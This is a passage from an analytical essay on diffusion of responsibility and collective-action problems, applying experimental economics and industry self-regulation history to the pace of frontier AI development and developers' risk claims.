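Diffusion of responsibility concerns how much duty people feel. A related problem is identifying who is actually responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to government decisions, in so many ways, that it can be hard even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the result.

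Thompson discussed two common ways to assign responsibility for a decision involving many officials. One is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything, but that person may have known nothing about the decision and had no real chance to change it. The other is to hold everybody responsible, which treats an official who objected like the one who pushed the decision through. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether the official acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

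Before the Challenger launch, engineers studied the damaged O-rings, their managers accepted the risk, and senior officials read summaries. Each could truthfully say that the decision had also depended on other people. If everyone's share of responsibility is small, each person may feel little duty to speak up, which is how the problem of many hands can become diffusion of responsibility. But the two can occur separately, because people can feel fully responsible even when outsiders can't tell who did what, or feel no responsibility for a decision they signed.

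### Eight people and eight mice

The experiment that most closely resembles an organization causing harm comes from the University of Bonn. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered participants €10 if they agreed to have a mouse killed. Participants saw a picture of a mouse, a description of how gas would kill it and a video of mice dying this way. The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and the laboratory would otherwise have killed them all, but participants learned this only afterwards.

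Some participants decided alone whether one mouse would be killed. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, at the same time and without talking to each other. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10, and if even one member of a group agreed, all eight mice died. A group member's choice therefore changed the outcome only if the other seven refused.

When deciding alone, 46.0% of 124 participants took the money. In groups, 58.6% of 128 did, and the mice died in all 16 groups. The researchers then replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could take €10 or let €15 go to the charity, and in groups of eight, if even one person took the money, the charity lost the whole €120 donation. In another version, the eight decided in turn, knowing what those before them had chosen. The researchers also had people make the charity decisions a second time.

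| Setting | Took the money | Took it in a second round |
|---|---|---|
| One mouse, deciding alone | 46.0% | – |
| Eight mice, group of eight | 58.6% | – |
| Charity, deciding alone | 39.7% | about 40% |
| Charity, group of eight at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| Charity, group of eight in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |

All the mice died mostly because of the rule that they survived only if all eight group members refused the money. Even if people in groups had taken the money only as often as people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in just 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, of groups. The better evidence for diffusion of responsibility is that 58.6% of people in groups took the money, compared with 46.0% of people deciding alone, though this difference is modest and only just statistically significant. The charity version found a larger difference in the same direction.

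Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a simple model. Let c be how bad a participant would feel about the deaths, measured in multiples of the value of €10, and let p be the chance that the participant is pivotal. Refusing saves the mice with probability p, so it has an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Taking the money gives 1 − c. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore takes the money when

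c ≤ 1/p

Someone deciding alone determines whether the mice die, so they take the €10 only if the deaths bother them less than the money pleases them. Someone who would want at least €40 to kill the mice alone will accept €10 in a group if they think there is at most a 25% chance that their choice will decide whether the mice die. The deaths bother this person just as much in either case.

As the model predicts, the less likely participants thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money, with a correlation of −0.54. However, their beliefs may not have caused their choices. Participants reported their beliefs right after choosing, so they may have been excusing themselves. To address this, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the charity results, and their beliefs were on average much the same as the participants'. Kind people may also expect others to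 be kind, in which case the correlation would partly reflect character. But people whose estimate of their own influence fell by ten points between the two charity rounds became about four percentage points more likely to take the money.

Participants greatly overestimated how likely their own choice was to decide the outcome. Given how people chose in the first charity round, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about 0.2%. The model implies that if participants had known this, almost all those who cared only about consequences would have taken the money. The overestimate kept some people from taking it, although their refusals saved no mice or donations in these groups. Correcting this mistake would therefore have made people behave worse, whereas correcting optimism bias should make them more careful.

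In both experiments, about 18% of participants who thought they had no chance of being pivotal still refused the money. Most people did respond to the odds of being pivotal, and this was clearest when they decided in turn. About a third took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once somebody had destroyed it.

Organizations sometimes use this effect deliberately. Falk and colleagues give the example of firing squads, in which several people shoot at once and often one of them, chosen at random, has a blank cartridge. No shooter can be sure of having killed the prisoner, which makes it easier to fire.

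### "Someone else will do it"

Even people with a great deal of influence can excuse causing harm by believing that others would cause it anyway. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, told members of parliament who wanted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place. Experiments can show when people use this argument, and the next section covers whether it is sound.

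Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran several experiments on what they call the replacement excuse. Participants could take a selfish, profitable action or forgo it. In some situations, a competitor could take the profit if they held back, and in others, nobody could. If people use the excuse, they should act selfishly more often when a competitor could take the profit.

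Whether people excused a selfish action on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise do it seemed to depend on whether they already shared a norm against it. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an earlier version of the two economists' paper, reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else would otherwise do so. The published version states only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

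Most people disapprove of killing animals for money, but nearly half of the participants in the mouse experiment agreed to it even when the decision was theirs alone, so the norm was evidently weak in that setting. A norm that most people follow when they act alone might survive competition better.

Researchers can also misread what weakens morals in such experiments. A 2013 study by Falk and Szech, which also used mice, seemed to show that trading in a market erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but their extra treatments showed that repeated play, not markets, caused the erosion. The later group experiment avoids this problem because everyone decided about the mice only once. In the charity version, repetition made people in groups more selfish but barely changed the choices of people deciding alone.

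This suggests that companies will find the excuse most tempting where people have not agreed on what counts as wrong. Almost every virologist would condemn a colleague who released a dangerous virus because another laboratory was about to do so, but there is much less agreement about how much testing a new AI model needs before release.

### Who should deal with the risks of AI

In early 2024, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed top executives at 1,000 large companies that develop, sell or use AI (*Responsible AI in the Global Context*, 2024). 88% of respondents placed the responsibility for reducing the risks of generative AI on the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

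Executives rated how far they agreed that the makers of these models, rather than the organizations using them, "will be responsible for the mitigation of all associated risks". Someone could agree because they thought this was fair, because they expected the law to require it, or because people tend to agree with survey statements. In answer to another statement, 72% said that employees and end-users would play a pivotal role in identifying and reducing risks, so many who assigned all the responsibility to the makers must also have expected their own staff to do some of the work.

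The companies' own safeguards were limited. Reuel and colleagues scored the companies from 0 to 100 on how many relevant safeguards they had fully implemented, and the average was about 35. The researchers suggest that companies may be hesitating because nobody has made clear who should manage the risks. That would be diffusion of responsibility, but the researchers don't report whether companies that put the responsibility on model makers had fewer safeguards than the others. A lack of skilled staff or money could also explain the low scores.

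Placing the responsibility on model makers may also be correct, since a company that rents a model can't retrain it. Experts on AI risk mostly agree. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 of them from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24.

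For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and again on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

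| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

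Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. These estimates may be too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is far below human extinction, so the percentages don't measure the chance of extinction.

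The experts also rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 to 5 for how responsible each was for dealing with a risk and how vulnerable each was to it. Across most risks, the median ratings were:

| Actor | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | not summarized |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 | 4–5 |

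Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard here, because the people with the most power to reduce the harm would not suffer most from it. Developers are vulnerable mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. The experts were more concerned about the risk *from* developers than the risk *to* them, so a developer that considered only the risk to itself would underestimate its responsibility.

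However, the experts assigned responsibility to types of actor, not to particular companies. The heads of two AI companies could both accept that developers bear the most responsibility, and each still think the other company should slow down first. Developers and governments could also wait for each other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility but none of them holds it. They think sharing can also help if each actor adds its own layer of protection and doesn't count on the others'.

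The ratings can't show which developer could make a difference by acting alone. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate these from who would be pivotal. An expert could therefore give developers a 5 because they build the models, while believing that no single developer could change the outcome.

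### Naming the person responsible

If responsibility weakens as more people share it, giving it to one named person might help. The second charity experiment gives some support for this, but the effect didn't last. When participants decided in turn, anyone who went first and took the money would visibly be the one who destroyed the donation. In the first round, 43.3% of those who went first took it, about the same as people deciding alone. By the second round, most groups had seen their donation destroyed, and 76.7% of those who went first took the money. Falk and colleagues also suggest other explanations for the restraint in the first round, such as hoping to set an example to the others.

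Britain has tried to counter diffusion of responsibility across its banking sector by holding individual managers accountable. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, banks have had to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The government first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the rules took effect.

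Holding named individuals responsible can stop people from passing responsibility along a chain, as a case at the bank TSB shows. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier was ready. Before individuals were named as responsible, a regulator would more likely have fined only the bank, and each manager could have blamed the supplier or a colleague.

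It is harder to say whether the rules have made banks safer. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed them in 2020, the great majority of firms said the rules had improved behaviour, but firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The rules applied to every British bank from the same day, so researchers can't compare British banks with and without them. Regulators have penalized few managers, which could mean managers are behaving better or the rules are hard to enforce.

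Making a manager answerable for a risk gives the manager a reason to reduce it, but also a reason to avoid writing down a high estimate of it. The manager also needs enough power to change the outcome. If NASA had named a Thiokol engineer as responsible for the O-rings without giving the engineer the power to stop the launch, it would only have chosen in advance whom to blame.

Even without a law requiring it, AI companies could make a named executive answer for what the company does. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 25.2% of companies had created a top executive post for responsible AI, while 45.5% spread at least some of the responsibility across business units. Some companies without such a post may have given the job to an existing executive. A named executive could no longer say that the decision had belonged to a colleague, but could still say that a rival would have released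 a similar model anyway.

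## Treating a risk as a collective-action problem

An executive who says that a rival would have released a similar model if their own company had held back may be right. In a collective-action problem, people who agree about a danger can all keep adding to it because each of them gains by doing so.

Suppose two firms, A and B, can each race to launch a product or hold back. Racing earns a firm 10 but adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each firm 60, so a firm that races costs itself and the other firm an average of 6 each.

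| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: +4 |
| A races | A: +4, B: −6 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A ends up 4 better off by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race, and both finish 2 worse off than if both had held back. Neither has underestimated the risk, and each can truthfully tell a pollster that the chance of disaster is 20%.

The firms face a collective-action problem only because they bear part of the damage. If the disaster cost each firm 120, racing would cost 12 to earn 10, and each firm would hold back without an agreement. If the harm fell entirely on the public, both firms would do best when both raced, and neither would want a pact. That would be a conflict between the industry and everyone else, which needs a different remedy, though leaders sometimes call such conflicts collective-action problems too.

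### Costly is not the same as useless

Collective-action framing means describing a risk as one that only joint action can reduce, whether or not that is true. The payoff table shows how the framing can mislead. If A holds back while B races, the chance of disaster still falls from 20% to 10%, although A has a good selfish reason to race because holding back would leave it with −6 instead of −2.

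A leader can easily go from believing "we would lose too much by holding back alone" to believing "holding back alone would achieve nothing". The leader can then rate the risk as grave for society but see nothing for the company to do except wait for an agreement. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, where a leader may accept that the company could help but think that somebody else should go first. The collective-action framing is a claim about consequences, so people can check it.

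In the experiment with the eight mice, one person's refusal saved none of them if anyone else in the group took the money. Most industrial dangers work differently. If each of five factories has a 2% chance of poisoning a river, a filter at one factory cuts the risk to the river by about two percentage points, whatever the other four do.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to give rough estimates of the size of this problem for AI. In the model, three identical developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI systems more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. The baseline scenario assumes, for illustration, that the developers spend half their computing power on capabilities, get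 through the most dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

The model measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, which adds up month by month and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower H. Three developers acting as one would accept the month if V were at least r, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.0025. A developer in a race accepts it only if

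V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is N times r because each developer counts its own loss in a catastrophe and ignores the losses of the others. With N at 3, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0825. A racing developer therefore turns down delays up to 33 times as valuable as the smallest one the three would accept together, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

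A common rule that binds all three developers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one developer slows to the pace the rule requires, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction under the rule. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

This is a strong case for joint action, but it doesn't show that one company can do nothing. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points is a very large effect, and most of it doesn't depend on the rivals' response. If they hadn't slowed at all, two-thirds of the hazard would have remained, and the chance would still have fallen to about 61%.

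The model can't show how real developers behave, because Gan chose κ to make its developers race at the assumed speed. If the prize is small compared with the rest of what is at stake, rivals may speed up when one developer slows a little.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Experiments with real money have tested when groups overcome collective-action problems. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could put up to €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their savings, depending on the group, and they knew the chance in advance.

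A fair share of the target was €20 each, so it is easy to work out whether paying was worthwhile.

| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Each keeps, if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% chance of loss were right to keep their money, because reaching the target would have cost more than the loss they could expect. The real failures were at 90%, where everyone stood to gain a great deal by cooperating. The five groups that failed there narrowly missed the target.

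Groups cooperated when members thought they were likely to suffer the loss themselves, so the explanations for the society-organization gap can reinforce each other. A chief executive with an optimism bias will see too little to gain from an agreement, which then fails because of what looks like everyone else's selfishness. The students who failed to pay lost their own savings, so a company whose product mostly endangers other people has less reason to contribute than they did.

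In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players in an experimental game knew about a shared danger. When a group knew exactly how much it had to contribute to avoid a disaster, it nearly always contributed enough. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute to avoid it.

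Suppose ten players will each lose €15 if their group falls short of a target, and each unit they contribute costs €1. If everyone knows that the target is 100 units and the other nine players have given 90, the last player will spend €10 to avoid losing €15. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units. The last player's ten units then lower the chance of falling short by ten percentage points, which is worth only €1.50 to that player. The same reduction is worth €15 to the whole group, so the group would still gain if everyone contributed, but no player has a financial reason to do so.

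Barrett and Dannenberg thought uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe explained why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they couldn't see the risk. It could explain the same behaviour in AI companies, since nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation recovered when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Research that locates the threshold more precisely may therefore do more for cooperation than research on how bad the catastrophe would be.

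Companies could also agree on a limit without knowing the true one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two founders of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under the proposal, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. An agreed limit is easier to aim for than an unknown one, but one company's restraint still wouldn't decide the outcome, so the agreement needs a penalty for companies that break it.

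Weak penalties can reduce cooperation. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick asked people to play managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to cut its emissions. Some faced a small risk of a small fine for breaking the agreement, and others faced no fine. The threat of a small fine made people more likely to break the agreement and to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Heavier penalties restored cooperation by making it profitable. These were role-plays, but they suggest that a token fine can lead managers to treat a duty as a business calculation.

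### "If we stop, someone less careful takes our place"

Under the payoff table, a company can argue that its restraint would be useless or worse only by claiming that others would do the same thing less safely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he says that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained Anthropic's founding idea that a careful developer could make the total risk lower than it would be if that developer didn't exist.

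The argument has four premises:

1. Others will build the product anyway.
2. We are more careful than they are.
3. Our taking part does not speed them up.
4. Being at the front lets us lower the total risk.

They don't all have to be true, because a strong one can make up for a weak one. Let p be the risk from the company's own products, and q the risk from whoever would replace it, if they took over all of its work. Let r be the share of the work they actually would take over. Let a be the risk the company adds by speeding up its rivals, and b the risk it removes by improving them. If the risks are small enough to add together, taking part lowers the total only if

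r × q + b > p + a

Suppose the company's own risk is 2%, its replacements' risk is 3%, and they would take over 60% of its work if it stayed out. Then r × q is 1.8%, which is less than 2%. Ignoring a and b, the company would slightly increase the total risk by taking part, even though it is a third safer than its replacements. If the replacements would take over all of its work, taking part would reduce the risk by one percentage point, but the company would cancel that reduction if it sped up its rivals enough to add one point.

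**Others will build it anyway.** Replacement is often partial. When an oil producer withdraws a barrel, rivals make up only about half of the emissions, according to the estimates described earlier. Very few companies have the money and staff to train the most capable models, so the rest may not be able to fill the gap quickly. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company held back, another would probably build much the same thing soon afterwards, so the argument depends on how much a few months of extra preparation are worth.

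Every company in an industry can believe that it is more careful than the others, but at least one must be wrong. Each company also has to compare itself with the companies that would actually replace it. If a US developer closed, its customers and engineers would probably go first to other US developers, so the carelessness of a foreign government would count for only part of q. The best defense of the claim is that some company is the most careful, and outsiders can check which one.

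Amodei largely concedes that his company speeds up the others, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, because each newcomer is another rival to beat. A defender of the company could answer that the model gives every newcomer its own computing power. Real companies compete for the same chips and staff, so closing one might leave more for the others.

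Amodei argues that being at the front lowers the total risk, through a mechanism he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is his own recollection and it supports his own strategy, and rivals may copy only the easy practices. Better safety can also encourage speed. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of computing power, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring it down to 4%, though the smaller drop is still well worth having.

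Poor self-judgment is most likely to distort the second premise, because leaders can show optimism bias when they compare their own firm with others. The fourth is nearly as vulnerable, because investors also want the company to be at the front, and leaders can credit their own example for any improvement at a rival. Leaders may get the third wrong through the actor–observer asymmetry, seeing their own speed as forced on them by competitors and the competitors' speed as ambition. They would then underestimate how much competitors are reacting to them.

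The first premise is about other people, so outsiders can test it more easily. It is still convenient to believe, but participants in the mouse experiment mostly erred by overestimating their own influence, so leaders who call replacement inevitable aren't necessarily fooling themselves.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, US nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book about INPO, is titled after how the operators saw their position, since another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They had a collective-action problem, and describing it that way led them to act.

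INPO sent teams that included engineers from other companies, graded each plant and revealed the grades to the assembled chief executives, who disliked ranking last in front of their peers. The federal regulator also helped. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticizing the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, it told the owner's board of directors that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry during the 1980s, but the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone.

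The chemical industry also responded to a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. In 1988 the US industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to follow codes on safety and pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported that members' plants had raised their toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

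During the period King and Lenox studied, Responsible Care had no outside inspectors and no real penalties, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following its standards. INPO had both, and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Competition also mattered because US electricity companies mostly sold power in separate territories, so they could teach a neighbour how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. Chemical companies, like AI developers, compete directly with each other.

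The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, falls between these two cases. According to Gan, the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has the inspectors that Responsible Care lacked, but it is voluntary, has no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audits and doesn't cover how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much by speeding up.

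### Pacing AI in 2026

Many people at the frontier developers now describe the speed of AI development as a collective-action problem. In July 2026, employees of several of them published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

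The letter is good evidence that these people are worried, but it doesn't show much about what they would give up, because it asks for an option to slow down without committing anyone to use it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei went further in September and called for a slower pace, and that the four biggest developers endorsed the idea within nine hours. Eleven weeks later, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

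Amodei's November essay announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

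The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modeled how much everyone else would benefit from the six-week delay to one Anthropic training run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the model's median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company's overall progress slows by less than six weeks.

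Both descriptions can be right, since Amodei measures the delay against Anthropic's lead and Lifland measures it against the arrival of the danger. A company gives up perhaps half of a three-month lead and postpones the danger by two or three days. A leader who thinks acting alone is a large and pointless sacrifice would expect this result. But the comparison leaves out the delay's stated purpose, which is better security. If that security stops somebody from stealing the model, Anthropic has lowered the risk from its own products without anyone else's cooperation.

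A company's choice of measure also affects how much it can achieve alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland projects that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait sounds like a smaller sacrifice than the six-week delay but would set automation back several times as long.

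Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, the United States would resume research as slowly as it can. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both accept that countries are racing each other, but they disagree about whether one country's restraint would persuade the other to negotiate or let it take the lead.

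David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, rejects the collective-action framing. In September he told the developers that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to their request for antitrust relief, saying it would let them form a cartel. In November he called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies asking for them. He wrote that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small firms that adapt AI models for businesses can't.

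The September remark assumes that the companies could keep to an unenforced agreement, which a collective-action problem prevents. It is a stronger argument against leaders who believe that a catastrophe would destroy their own company. If the loss in the payoff table is large enough, a firm holds back even if the others don't. But a big enough prize can outweigh that loss.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. A rule that benefits its sponsors can still be a good rule, but their support is weaker evidence that it is. Sacks's complaint about small firms depends on what the rule covers. Earlier in 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that testing be mandatory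 only for models above a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most of the firms Sacks has in mind.

The same pattern may exist among people who work on national security, who tend to see AI as a contest between countries. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and experts. Its release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. It also reports that 61% put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI.

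According to the summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the 61% is the share of respondents whose estimate of the risk equalled or exceeded the limit they considered acceptable, among those who gave both answers. Respondents were not asked directly whether the risk was too high. Someone could also think the risk had passed their limit and still oppose slowing down alone because they expected China to carry on.

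The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and its respondents aren't a random sample. According to the institute, respondents strongly agreed on mandatory regulation in their anonymous answers but have not broadly called for it in public. Each may be waiting for others to speak first, which would itself be a small collective-action problem.

### Telling a real problem from an excuse

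Some leaders who describe a risk as a collective-action problem want everyone to hold back, and would do so themselves if the others did. Others want the race to continue and use the problem as an excuse. Both say they lack an agreement, so it is hard to tell them apart until someone offers one.

The most direct test of whether a company is sincere is whether it will make a conditional offer that says what it would stop doing, which rivals would have to stop too, and how each could check the others. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is a serious commitment if he means it, but it depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, so it isn't an offer that a rival can accept. The AI Futures Project's plan is closer to a conditional offer, since it asks the United States to move first and makes the next steps depend on China. Competition law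 makes such offers riskier for companies than for governments. However, Gan notes that under US guidance, joint work on standards is judged case by case, which may leave room for safety agreements that don't affect prices or output.

Supporting a binding rule is the next best thing, because a rule solves the problem the company says it has. Several leaders now do this, at least in words. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", and Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model and has promised substantial money to support Anthropic's legislative proposals. Such support means more if the rule would hurt the company asking for it. For example, a waiting period for new frontier models would fall hardest on the few developers that have them. Support would mean even more if the company maintained it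 after falling behind, when a slowdown would take away its chance to catch up.

A company can take some precautions regardless of what its rivals do. If it guards its weights badly, hides its accidents or refuses to admit outside evaluators, it can't blame the race unless doing better would slow it down meaningfully. Anthropic committed to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's without waiting for anyone else. Leaders who can blame the race tend to do so for everything, including measures they could easily take alone.

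A fourth test, whether Anthropic's rivals slow down while its training run is on hold, would be of limited use. Slowing down would be good evidence that fear of falling behind was driving them. But if they kept racing, that would be little evidence of anything, because in the payoff table a firm with a genuine collective-action problem also races when the other holds back. Their lobbyists' work on a particular bill would be more informative.

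## What AI developers say about their own models and about the field

People at the frontier developers usually speak as individuals when they assess the risk from the whole field, in interviews and on social media, and some give percentages. The companies assess their own models in formal documents that describe the risk in words or report whether a model has reached a threshold. The two kinds of assessment seldom cover the same harm or period, so a high estimate for the field doesn't necessarily conflict with a low one for a company's own models.

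### The danger from the field

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

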